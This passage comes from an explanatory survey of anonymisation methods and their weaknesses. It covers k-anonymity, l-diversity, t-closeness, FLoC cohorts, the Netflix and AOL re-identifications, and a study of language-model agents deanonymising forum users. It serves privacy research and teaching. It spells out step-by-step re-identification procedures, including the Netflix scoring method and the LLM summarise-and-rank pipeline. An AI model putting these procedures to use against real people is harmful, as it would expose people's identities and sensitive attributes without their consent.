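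A central server then grouped strings that began with the same bits, using beginnings short enough for every group to reach the minimum size. Suppose the minimum is 2,000 and 5,000 strings begin with 0110. If 2,600 of them continue with 0 and 2,400 with 1, each set can be a cohort, but neither can be divided again. The server sent the list of beginnings and cohort numbers back to the browsers, which could then look up their own cohort. (Alessandro Epasto, who led the work on parallel minimum-size clustering, was also the first author of Google's paper on this method.)

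Google automatically enrolled millions of Chrome users in its 2021 test of FLoC. The test had 33,872 cohorts, each with at least 2,000 users. Google blocked about 2.3% of the cohorts because their members visited some sensitive category of site, such as medical or religious sites, far more often than other users did.

### Cohort numbers as identifiers

A browser's cohort can change as its history changes. A tracker that sees the same browser on one site for several weeks can store the sequence of cohort numbers, and look for the same sequence on other sites. Berke and Calacci illustrate the problem with six devices and a minimum cohort size of three:

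| Device | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each cohort has three members every week, but after two weeks devices 1 and 6 have unique sequences, and after three weeks all six do.

To test this on real histories, they used a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 US computers, whose owners had agreed to let a market research company record it. They split the data into 305,312 four-week samples and computed new cohorts of at least 2,000 for each week. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95% after four. With about 100 cohorts per week, there are only 10,000 possible sequences after two weeks, but a million after three and 100 million after four.

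Google's trial had far more cohorts (33,872), which allow 1.15 billion two-week sequences. If 100 million browsers were assigned cohorts at random each week, about 92% would have a unique sequence after two weeks. The true share would have been lower, since people revisit the same sites and often stay in similar cohorts. Berke and Calacci point out that more users make the problem worse, because a fixed minimum size then allows more cohorts. Larger cohorts or less frequent updates would help but make cohorts less useful to advertisers.

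The test assumed weekly updates, although Google had not settled on a frequency. A tracker can also use a unique sequence only if it sees the browser on both sites in each of those weeks. If someone visits a site once, the tracker gets a single number shared with thousands of others, though it can combine that number with other details about the device.

Berke and Calacci also examined whether cohorts revealed race or household income. Browsing habits differed clearly between racial and income groups, yet cohorts with an unusually high share of one group were no more common than chance would produce. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, partly because the cohorts were small. The samples averaged about 22,000 computers, so the test mainly used a minimum cohort size of 30. In a random cohort of 30, a group that makes up 13% of the population will exceed 23% about 9% of the time, and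 this random variation could hide modest concentrations. FLoC may also have been poor at grouping people with similar interests.

### Withdrawal and successors

Google cancelled FLoC at the start of 2022 "with little explanation", as Berke and Calacci put it, so its reasons are uncertain. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) summarises several objections that critics had raised besides tracking over time. Users had to trust a single company to enforce the minimum size. An attacker could run thousands of fake browsers and isolate a real person among them, because the server counted browsers rather than people. Advertisers did not know how to interpret a cohort number.

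The replacement, Topics, did not use cohorts. The browser inferred broad interests from recent browsing and shared some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. A companion system, Protected Audience, ran the ad auction inside the browser so that advertisers could reach people who had visited a particular site. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies found trackers could still re-identify people by collecting their topics over time.

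In 2024 Google decided to keep third-party cookies on by default, and on 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire both systems and remove them from Chrome in July 2026. Grib and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week in the months before the announcement. They found that only a handful of companies used most of the new tools, and that their use was already declining. Three-quarters of the sites still used ordinary third-party cookies.

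## What a group reveals about its members' sensitive values

A group can meet the minimum size and still reveal something about all its members, which is why Google blocked some of its cohorts. In the hospital's table, everyone in Carl's group has cancer, so an attacker who knows he is in it learns his diagnosis, and would learn it even if the group held 3,000 cancer patients instead of three.

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues describe a homogeneity attack, in which an attacker learns a person's sensitive value because everyone in the group shares it. They estimate how often this would be possible by chance, using an example of 60,000 people in groups of five and a sensitive attribute with three values, unrelated to the quasi-identifier. If the values are equally common, the probability that all five members of a group share the same value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81.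 About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then be uniform, exposing the sensitive values of about 740 people. With groups of ten, the expected number of uniform groups falls below one.

Larger groups make it less likely that all members share a sensitive value by chance, but they help much less when the sensitive attribute depends on the quasi-identifier, as illness depends on age. If 90% of the patients of some age and district have the same illness, all ten members of a group drawn from them will have it 35% of the time. Even when some members don't have it, an attacker can usually guess a member's illness with high confidence.

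### Ruling out values

The records in Nora's group list three illnesses: flu, asthma and diabetes. A colleague who knows she does not have diabetes can narrow her illness to flu or asthma. If the colleague also knows she was in hospital in July, when flu is rare, asthma is by far the most likely diagnosis. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a background-knowledge attack.

The attacker can also use statistical knowledge. "l-Diversity: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity" gives the example of Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman in a group with two cases of heart disease and two of viral infection. The attacker knows that heart disease is rare among Japanese people. For each diagnosis, the attacker multiplies the number of rows by how common the diagnosis is among people like Umeko, relative to everyone who fits the group's description. If heart disease is a tenth as common among people like her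 as in that wider population, and viral infection is equally common in both, the weights are 0.2 and 2. The chance that she has a viral infection is then 2/2.2, or 91%, compared with 50% from counting rows alone.

An attacker who can rule out an illness for the target weakens the target's privacy more than one who knows another patient's diagnosis, because the attacker can eliminate every row with that illness instead of just one row.

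### ℓ-diversity

Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore require each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values, which they call ℓ-diversity. An attacker must then rule out at least ℓ − 1 values to be certain of a member's diagnosis. The data holder can choose an ℓ large enough that few people would know enough facts to do this, without knowing which facts the attacker has.

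The simplest version, distinct ℓ-diversity, counts the different values in a group. It allows one value to dominate, so entropy ℓ-diversity also takes their frequencies into account. If a share p of the group has a given value, that value contributes −p log₂ p to the group's entropy. The total must be at least log₂ ℓ. For example, if half of a group of four have cancer, one has heart disease and one has a viral infection, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, the group satisfies the condition for ℓ up to 2.8. The table gives the largest ℓ that some groups reach under each version:

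| Diagnoses in the group | Distinct ℓ | Entropy ℓ | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flu, 1 asthma, 1 diabetes (Nora) | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 cancer (Carl) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 cancer, 1 heart disease, 1 viral infection | 3 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 7 cancer, 3 different other illnesses | 4 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 98 cancer, 1 flu, 1 asthma | 3 | 1.1 | 98% |

The group with seven cancer patients passes the entropy test for ℓ = 2, although an attacker who guessed cancer would be right 70% of the time. It fails a stricter version, even for ℓ = 2, which requires that no value belong to more than 1/ℓ of a group. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity*, by Xiao, Yi and Tao, describes this stricter version as widely adopted.

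Some tables cannot be made diverse. If 90% of a clinic's patients have heart problems, then however the patients are grouped, at least 90% of the patients in some group will have them. Machanavajjhala and colleagues suggest exempting values that the clinic may safely reveal, such as heart problems, which everyone already assumes its patients have.

When a group has several sensitive attributes, knowing something about one can also reveal another. Take a group of four with these incomes and diagnoses: low and flu, low and asthma, middle and cancer, high and cancer. Each attribute has three different values, but anyone who knows that a member's income is not low learns that this person has cancer. To prevent this, the holder must treat income as part of the quasi-identifier when testing the diagnoses, and diagnosis as part of it when testing the incomes, which requires larger groups.

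Finding the ℓ-diverse table with the fewest stars is at least as hard as the same problem for k-anonymity. If every patient has a different diagnosis, any group of ℓ patients is ℓ-diverse, so the two problems are the same when k = ℓ. Xiao and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard when the sensitive attribute has only three values. With two values and ℓ = 2, it can be solved in polynomial time. Every group must then have equally many patients with each value, which is possible only if exactly half the patients in the table have each value. Such groups can be split into mixed pairs without adding stars, and standard matching algorithms find the pairs that need the fewest stars.

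For the general problem, Xiao and colleagues give a fast algorithm that uses at most ℓ × d times the minimum number of stars, where d is the number of columns in the quasi-identifier. For ℓ = 3 and five columns, the factor is 15, so the guarantee is useful only if the best solution stars out fewer than one cell in 15. On all the data they tested, the algorithm finished early enough to guarantee a factor of d instead.

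### Diverse groups that still reveal something

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, show that diversity is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes insufficient. They illustrate the first problem with a table of 10,000 virus tests, 1% of them positive. Few people would mind others knowing they tested negative, so a group with only negative results does little harm. But 2-diversity requires every group to include at least one of the 100 positive results, so there can be at most 100 groups, and the quasi-identifiers become very coarse.

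Suppose half the members of one group tested positive. The group is 2-diverse under every version above, but anyone who knows that a person is in it raises their estimate of that person's chance of infection from 1% to 50%. Entropy also doesn't depend on which value is more common. A group with 49 positive results and one negative has the same entropy as a group with one positive and 49 negative, although the chance of infection is 98% in the first and 2% in the second.

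Different values can also mean nearly the same thing. A group whose diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but every member has a stomach disease. To see how common this is, Li and colleagues sorted the 14 occupations in the Adult census data into three classes of similar jobs. They then generated 21 tables with entropy 2-diversity, none coarser than necessary. In 13 of them, at least one group had all its members in the same class.

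### t-closeness

Li and colleagues propose t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in every group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. Google's check on its cohorts followed similar reasoning.

"t-Closeness: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity and l-Diversity" uses the earth mover's distance to compare the distribution of sensitive values in a group with the distribution in the whole table. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work is each share of people multiplied by how far it moves, added up over all the shares. Suppose nine people earn 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 11 thousand dollars, and the distance from 3 to 11 counts as 1, so each step of a thousand counts as 1/8. To match the whole table, the group earning 3, 4 and 5 has to move up three steps on average, so its distance is 3/8, or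 0.375. A group earning 6, 8 and 11 has to move down only 1⅓ steps on average, so its distance is 0.167. Both groups are 3-diverse, but the first reveals that all its members are poorly paid.

For illnesses, the holder can use a hierarchy in which two stomach diseases are closer to each other than either is to flu. If all values are treated as equally far apart, the distance is the share of the group's values that would have to change to match the table. The group in which half tested positive is at distance 0.49 from the table. With t = 0.1, no group could have more than 11% positive results.

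A t-closeness threshold of 0.1 still allows the estimated chance of infection to rise elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker learns more from this rise than from one from 40% to 50%, although both have a distance of 0.1. They recommend combining t-closeness with k-anonymity, because a group can have the same distribution of sensitive values as the whole table and still be small enough for re-identification.

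Li and colleagues justify t-closeness by distinguishing learning about a population from learning about a person. Someone might believe that 0.1% of people have the virus, learn from the whole table that the share is 1%, and then see that it is 50% in a neighbour's group. t-closeness limits only the last change, from 1% to 50%. Any release of the sensitive column reveals the overall share, and correcting a mistaken belief about it may be the reason for publishing.

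But researchers often want to know how outcomes differ between groups. In the hospital's table, both groups are at distance 0.5 from the whole, because everyone in Carl's group has cancer and nobody in Nora's does. With t = 0, the only possible release puts all six patients in one group aged 20–49, half of them with cancer, which hides the fact that only the older patients have it. As t approaches zero, every table loses its link between quasi-identifiers and outcomes in this way. Li and colleagues accept this loss because they regard a clear view of that link as attribute disclosure. They found that t = 0.2 hardly reduced data quality on the Adult dataset, but they measured quality only by group size, which does not show whether a researcher could still detect the link.

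### The deFinetti attack

The 1/ℓ limit on an attacker's confidence assumes that the attacker looks at one group at a time. Kifer (2009), in *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti’s Theorem*, showed how to use the other groups as well. He attacked a method called Anatomy, which publishes exact quasi-identifiers and lists each group's sensitive values separately. His example has twelve patients in pairs:

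| Group | Members | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two smokers | cancer, flu |
| 2 | two non-smokers | flu, none |
| 3 | a smoker and a non-smoker | cancer, none |
| 4 | two smokers | cancer, none |
| 5 | two non-smokers | flu, none |
| 6 | a smoker and a non-smoker | cancer, none |

An attacker who looked only at group 6 would give each member a 50% chance of having cancer. But cancer occurs in every group with a smoker and in neither of the two groups without one, which suggests that smokers in this population are more likely to have it. Kifer calculates that the non-smoker in group 6 has only about a 16% chance of having cancer, so the smoker has about an 84% chance.

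The attack takes its name from a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the records carries no information, one can treat them as independent draws from a single distribution that the attacker does not know. Every group then provides evidence about that distribution, and so about the members of every other group. Kifer's algorithm works as follows:

1. Assign the sensitive values in each group to its members at random.
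2. Fit a naive Bayes classifier to this assignment. Such a classifier estimates how common each attribute value is among people with each sensitive value, then multiplies these frequencies to make a prediction.
3. Reassign the values within each group, favouring assignments that the classifier considers likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, discard the first half of the results, and count how often the target received each value in the rest.

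The attack was tested on 30,162 records from the Adult dataset, with occupation as the sensitive attribute and no two people in a group sharing an occupation. It identified the correct occupation for 77% of people in groups of two, 58% in groups of three and 41% in groups of four, compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for random guessing within the group. In the groups of four, it predicted an occupation with at least 80% confidence for about one person in nine, and about two-thirds of those predictions were correct. The errors also matter because, as Kifer points out, a false inference can harm someone if other people find it convincing.

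Kifer tested the attack only on Anatomy, but expects similar attacks to work on generalised tables. If a table gives ages in bands, the attacker cannot compare people within a band directly, but can assume that people of similar age have similar risks. For example, if older groups have more heart disease, the single case in a group aged 16–45 is more likely to be a 45-year-old than a younger member. Wong (2011) notes that the information that makes an anonymised table useful also helps the attacker.

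### A person or a population

Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of inference either. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) trained a naive Bayes classifier using only counts, such as the number of people in each occupation with each level of education. He added enough random noise to the counts to hide any one person's contribution. At common settings, the noise changed each count by less than a hundred, which matters little with 30,718 people. The classifier still learned to predict occupation and marital status, and it was about as accurate for people whose records he had withheld as for those in the data. For a quarter of the people, it predicted marital status with more than 80% confidence.

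Clifton and Tassa argue in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* that such results show the deFinetti attack is no reason to abandon minimum group sizes in favour of differential privacy. They also deny that predicting someone's value from general patterns is a breach of privacy. If a study finds that smokers often get cancer, people will expect a smoker to be at risk whether or not that smoker took part. A rule against such inferences would forbid the finding and remove most reasons for publishing data. They would call an attack a breach only if it worked significantly better on people in the table than on people outside it.

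Cormode agrees that his attack does not violate the guarantee of differential privacy, but still considers it a threat to individuals. An attacker who becomes confident of someone's diagnosis does not care whether that person took part in the study. By Dalenius's definition, disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. Cormode gives the example of a genetic study that cost millions of dollars. No attacker would pay for such a study to predict one person's illness, but anyone can use its published statistics for free. The people affected may include many who never agreed to take part and had no chance to refuse.

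Clifton and Tassa knew of no study that applied their test to Kifer's deFinetti attack. They cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on anonymised tables was almost equally accurate on the original records and on new ones. That experiment does not settle whether the attack would pass the test, because the attack also uses the list of values in the target's group. For a member of a group of two, the attacker chooses between only two occupations and is right 77% of the time. For someone outside the table, the attacker has no such list and must choose among all fourteen. On the same dataset, Brickell and Shmatikov's attacker, who knew people's exact age, sex and race, guessed occupation correctly only 23.7% of the time. The two attackers used different columns, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Kifer's attack would fail Clifton and Tassa's test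 and count as a breach. A person who stayed out of the table would avoid this extra risk, but anyone could still make predictions about them from patterns in other people's records.

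## Re-identification in data with many attributes per person

The protections described so far all require the data holder to decide which attributes an outsider could know. This is hard for records of films rated, goods bought, places visited or words typed, because different outsiders know different parts of a record. A colleague may know three films that someone discussed at lunch, and a sister may know three others. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, therefore drop the division into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. In their model, an attacker can use anything they know about a person to identify that person's record, and then learn the rest of it.

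Although hundreds of people may have seen the same film, a few ratings together usually identify a person, because each person has rated only a tiny fraction of the thousands of films available and two people seldom have many ratings in common. Suppose no other record agrees with the target's on more than half of its ratings. If the attacker knows m of the target's ratings, chosen at random, any given other record matches all of them with probability at most 1/2^m. Among 480,000 people, 26 ratings bring the expected number of false matches below 0.01. With ten times as many people, the attacker needs only three more ratings, so a larger dataset gives little protection. Real attacks need far fewer than 26 ratings, because most records have much less than half in common.

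### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict its customers' movie ratings. For the contest, it published 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, without their names. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the release with the rating histories of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other.

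Their attack starts from a few films that the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates:

1. Give every record in the dataset a score. For each known film, an exactly matching rating earns one point and an exactly matching date another. A rating that is one star off earns about 0.51, and a date that is 14 days off earns 0.63.
2. Multiply the points for each film by a weight, which is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
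3. Compare the two highest scores. If the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, accept the best record. Otherwise, report that there is no match.

A wrong date or rating lowers the correct record's score but does not rule the record out, whereas it would in the exact join that Sweeney used in Massachusetts. Step 3 guards against false matches when the target is among the seven-eighths of customers whose records Netflix did not publish. To test this step, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again. The attack usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

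| What the attacker knows | Subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| 8 films, up to 2 of them wrong, dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, up to 2 of them wrong, no dates | 84% |

For the 32% of subscribers who could not be identified from two films, about three bits of uncertainty remained, equivalent to eight equally likely candidates. An attacker can often use obscure films too, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500.

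In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the public ratings of a few dozen people on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Two of them matched Netflix records whose scores were 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best. For nearly all the others, the gap was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches with the people concerned, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the records included opinions on political and religious films that the person had not rated publicly. The sample was too small to estimate what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

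### Searches and locations

Narayanan and Shmatikov also mention search logs that the internet company AOL published in August 2006 and soon withdrew. AOL had replaced users' names with numbers, but all of a person's searches still carried the same number. Reporters at the New York Times identified one user as a woman in Georgia from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. A combination of searches can identify someone even if no single search does, and AOL could hardly have listed the identifying combinations in advance.

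Location records are just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people, which gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four random points from a person's trace were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only as about the 1/10 power of the resolution. By that rule, making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share of unique people by only about a fifth, and cutting that share in half would require data about a thousand times coarser. The share also depends on the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points identified nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, where people made fewer calls.

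Cavoukian and Castro objected that de Montjoye's team had not re-identified anyone and that four points are hard to obtain. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) reply that many people post their whereabouts on social networks and that two random points are enough to distinguish more than half the people in the data. Those two points are often home and work, which colleagues and neighbours know.

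Phone companies also sell counts of how many phones were in each area each hour, usually leaving out the smallest counts. In 2017 Xu and colleagues reported that they could reconstruct individual traces from such counts with 73–91% accuracy. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, doubt that these reconstructions reveal much. Someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in one of those two places 75% of the time. An attacker who knows both places already has most of the trace, and Xu's team did not report accuracy for the rest of it.

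### Unique in a sample or in the population

A person who is unique in a dataset may have a double outside it, someone with the same attributes. Suppose everyone in a country has exactly one double, and a company releases a random 5% of the records. About 95% of the people in the sample will look unique because their doubles are missing, but nobody is unique in the population. An attacker who picks one of the two people a record fits will be wrong half the time. IAPP's *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall* makes this objection to a later study of credit card purchases by de Montjoye's group. It calculates that 90% of a sample can be unique even when less than 1% of the population is.

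In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimate uniqueness in the population from the sample alone. They fit a model of how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is related. They use it to calculate p, the probability that a random person has the target's exact combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares that combination is (1 − p)^(n−1).

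The model gives a 58% chance that Governor Weld's ZIP code, birth date and sex were unique to him, close to Barth-Jones's 62–66%. On average, 0.54 other people would share these details. Sweeney's match had a higher chance of being correct, 77%, because a match can be right even when someone else shares the same details. If the medical file had also listed his five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

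Rocher and colleagues trained the model on 1% samples of 210 populations, drawn from censuses and surveys, for which they knew which records were unique. Of the records with a predicted probability of uniqueness above 95%, about one in fifteen was not unique. They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Their abstract goes further, claiming that 99.98% of Americans "would be correctly re-identified in any dataset" with 15 such attributes. This claim is too strong, because an attacker would also need a source that lists all 15 correctly next to a name. The census study by Abowd and colleagues showed that even ages and addresses are often wrong in commercial files.

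Stephen Evans, a medical statistician, raises a different objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019). He says almost all the study's examples include exact birth dates and postcodes, which British medical research databases withhold. He adds that only genuine researchers can use those databases. Such restrictions can fail, however. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) discuss repeated leaks from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers.

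The model also assumes that the dataset is a random sample of the population, or that the holder has weighted it to resemble one. A hospital's patients are not a random sample, so Rocher and colleagues suggest training the model on census data first.

The share of people who are unique in a dataset can also understate the risk of re-identification. Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, note that a dataset with no unique people can still give an attacker a 50% chance of a correct match, as happens when each person shares their attributes with exactly one other. That is well above the 9% limit used by the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada. Jiang and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate the success rate of a specific attack.

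### How quickly groups empty

A data holder could try to avoid the problem by treating every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier. Charu Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, shows why this fails when there are many attributes. Suppose the holder keeps only one bit about each attribute, namely whether a person is in the upper or lower half of the population. With d attributes, there are 2^d possible combinations, or cells. If the attributes are independent, 300 million people, roughly the US population at the time, spread over the cells like this:

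| Attributes | Cells | Average people per cell | Occupied cells with at least two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 286 | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 34 million | 8.9 | 99.9% |
| 28 | 268 million | 1.1 | 46% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.28 | 13% |
| 35 | 34 billion | 0.009 | 0.4% |

With 35 attributes, almost everyone is alone in a cell, even though the data are so coarse that age would be recorded only as "older" or "younger". With the world's population of six billion, it would take only four or five more attributes to reach the same point. Real attributes are related to each other, so cells empty more slowly, but the pattern is similar. In Charu Aggarwal's simulations with 10,000 clustered records, almost no record shared a cell with another once there were more than 45 attributes.

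Choosing the groups by clustering does not solve the problem, because in high dimensions the nearest record is almost as far away as the farthest. For random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the average distance from one corner is about 5.8 with 100 attributes, and the standard deviation is 0.26. With 10,000 attributes, the average grows to 57.7 but the standard deviation stays at 0.26, so nearly all points are almost equally far from the corner.

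Charu Aggarwal measures information loss as the largest distance within a group divided by the largest distance in the whole dataset. He proves that, for independent attributes, this ratio approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows, even for groups of two. A cluster centre then describes its members little better than a random record would. In simulated shopping baskets, the loss reached 50–60% when an attacker could know about 50 or 60 items. Goldsteen and colleagues found a similar problem in real shopping histories, where even k = 2 ruined a classifier's accuracy.

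Sánchez and colleagues responded to the credit card study with an example of purchase data they had made k-anonymous. De Montjoye and Pentland (2021), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, object that the example's synthetic dataset "bears no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". Charu Aggarwal's result supports this objection when an attacker could know any of the purchases. The result does not apply if the data holder first reduces each person's history to a few broad facts, such as monthly spending on food, but researchers then lose the individual purchases.

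### Re-identification by language models

Posts and conversations have no columns for a data holder to generalise, but they contain clues, such as a former employer, a conference or an unusual hobby, that skilled investigators have long used to identify anonymous writers. This work took hours per person, so people were fairly safe unless someone had a special reason to pursue them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can automate it.

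The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent, a model that can search the web on its own, then tried to identify each user. It correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

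Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews. Anthropic had published 125 conversations in which its AI asked scientists how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. The team chose 33 scientists who described their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the team judged nine of the names correct, though it had to check them by hand and could not be certain. In an earlier attack on the same interviews, Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching their projects to published papers.

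Searching the open web makes it hard to know how many candidates the agent considered. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed pool of candidates, with the same overall plan as the Netflix attack:

1. Have a model summarise what each person's text reveals about them.
2. Convert the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and find the 15 to 100 candidates closest to the target.
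3. Have a model compare these candidates with the target and choose the most likely one. In some of the tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Estimate how confident the match is, and give no answer below a chosen threshold.

The threshold determines the balance between precision, the share of answers that are right, and recall, the share of targets the attack correctly identifies. The table shows recall when the threshold is strict enough for 99% precision:

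| Task | Targets | Candidates | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45% |
| Match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum to their posts in specialised ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier comments to those from after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third |

A version of the Netflix attack identified almost nobody in any of these tasks. On the LinkedIn task, steps 1 and 2 alone reached a recall of 4.4%, so most of the success came from the model comparing candidates. Recall was low in the film task because the model-based attack used only opinions about films, and about half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3% of users with one film in common but 48% of those with ten or more.

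Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The 99% precision also depends on every target being in the pool. Suppose an attack correctly identifies half the targets who are in the pool and wrongly names someone for 1% of those who are not. Its precision is 98% if half the targets are in the pool, but only 34% if one in a hundred is. Francis and Wagner criticise research on membership inference for ignoring this effect.

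Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This would require no more than about one false match per million targets without a match. Their test included only 5,000 such targets, which is far too few to establish so low an error rate, even if the attack made no false matches among them.

The strongest result is that trying to identify someone costs only one to four dollars. An attacker can therefore try a thousand people for no more than a few thousand dollars, and no longer needs a reason to suspect anyone in particular. The tests used models such as GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such attacks, because summarising, searching and ranking all look like ordinary requests. Some text is less revealing, however. In an earlier study they cite,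 even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

### Larger pools of candidates

A re-identification attack that works on a thousand people may fail on a million, because more candidates resemble the target. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, try to predict this decline in accuracy from small experiments. When an attack matches records exactly on fixed attributes, people with the same values form a group, and a group of any size yields one correct match on average. The average chance of a correct match is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of records. This ratio declines as the population grows, because new people increasingly fall into existing groups.

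Rocher and colleagues' formula uses two numbers to describe how identification accuracy declines as the population grows. One measures how much information the attacker's knowledge carries on average, and the other measures how much of the population has rare combinations of attributes. If an attack identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, the formula predicts about 21% for a pool of 10,000. The researchers checked the formula on 476 sets of results, including attacks that used demographic data, phone apps, faces and writing style. When they predicted accuracy for populations ten times larger, the typical error was about five percentage points.

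The formula has a theoretical basis only for exact matching, although it also fitted the other attacks well. In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the experiments seem to assume an attacker is equally likely to know any set of attributes. Real attackers learn some facts, such as where someone works, much more easily than others.

The formula also gives a reason for caution about extrapolating the results of language-model attacks to larger pools. Lermen and colleagues measured a recall of 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, both at 90% precision. They then assumed that recall falls by the same amount each time the pool grows tenfold, which gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. In Rocher's example, the same assumption would predict 61% for a pool of 10,000 instead of 21%. Recall at a fixed precision is not quite what Rocher's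 formula describes, so the language-model attack's recall may fall more slowly, but nobody has measured it at that scale. The pool of 89,000 they tested is already almost as large as the population of Cambridge when Sweeney looked for Weld.

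## Combining several releases

An attacker's auxiliary information can itself be an anonymised release. Suppose someone knows that Omar is 27 and has been to two hospitals for the same illness. In the first hospital's table, he is in group A, which lists flu, asthma and diabetes. The second hospital has also published a 3-anonymous table, and its group for patients in their twenties lists diabetes, fracture and migraine. Each table alone leaves three possible illnesses, but only diabetes is in both lists, so Omar has diabetes.

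Both hospitals followed the rule, and neither could have prevented this without knowing what the other would publish. In technical terms, k-anonymity does not compose: several releases can each satisfy it and still identify someone together, as the weekly cohort numbers in Google's FLoC did. (Differential privacy does compose, because the limits for separate releases add up to a limit for all of them.)

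### Intersecting groups

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) calls this an intersection attack. It works when data holders publish each group's sensitive values unchanged and the attacker can tell which group the target is in. The right group is usually obvious from published bands and only somewhat harder to find from cluster centres. On microaggregated census data, picking the nearest centre gave the right group for about 70% of people.

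To measure the damage, Ganta and colleagues drew two samples from the same census file, with 5,000 people in both, and anonymised each sample separately. Occupation was the sensitive attribute. They did this with the Adult dataset and with a larger census extract, IPUMS, which covers 70,187 people. With k = 5, the attack had these results for the 5,000 people in both samples:

| Dataset | Possible occupations | Occupation revealed exactly | Narrowed to four or fewer |
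|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | about 12% | more than 60% |
| IPUMS | 247 | about 60% | about 95% |

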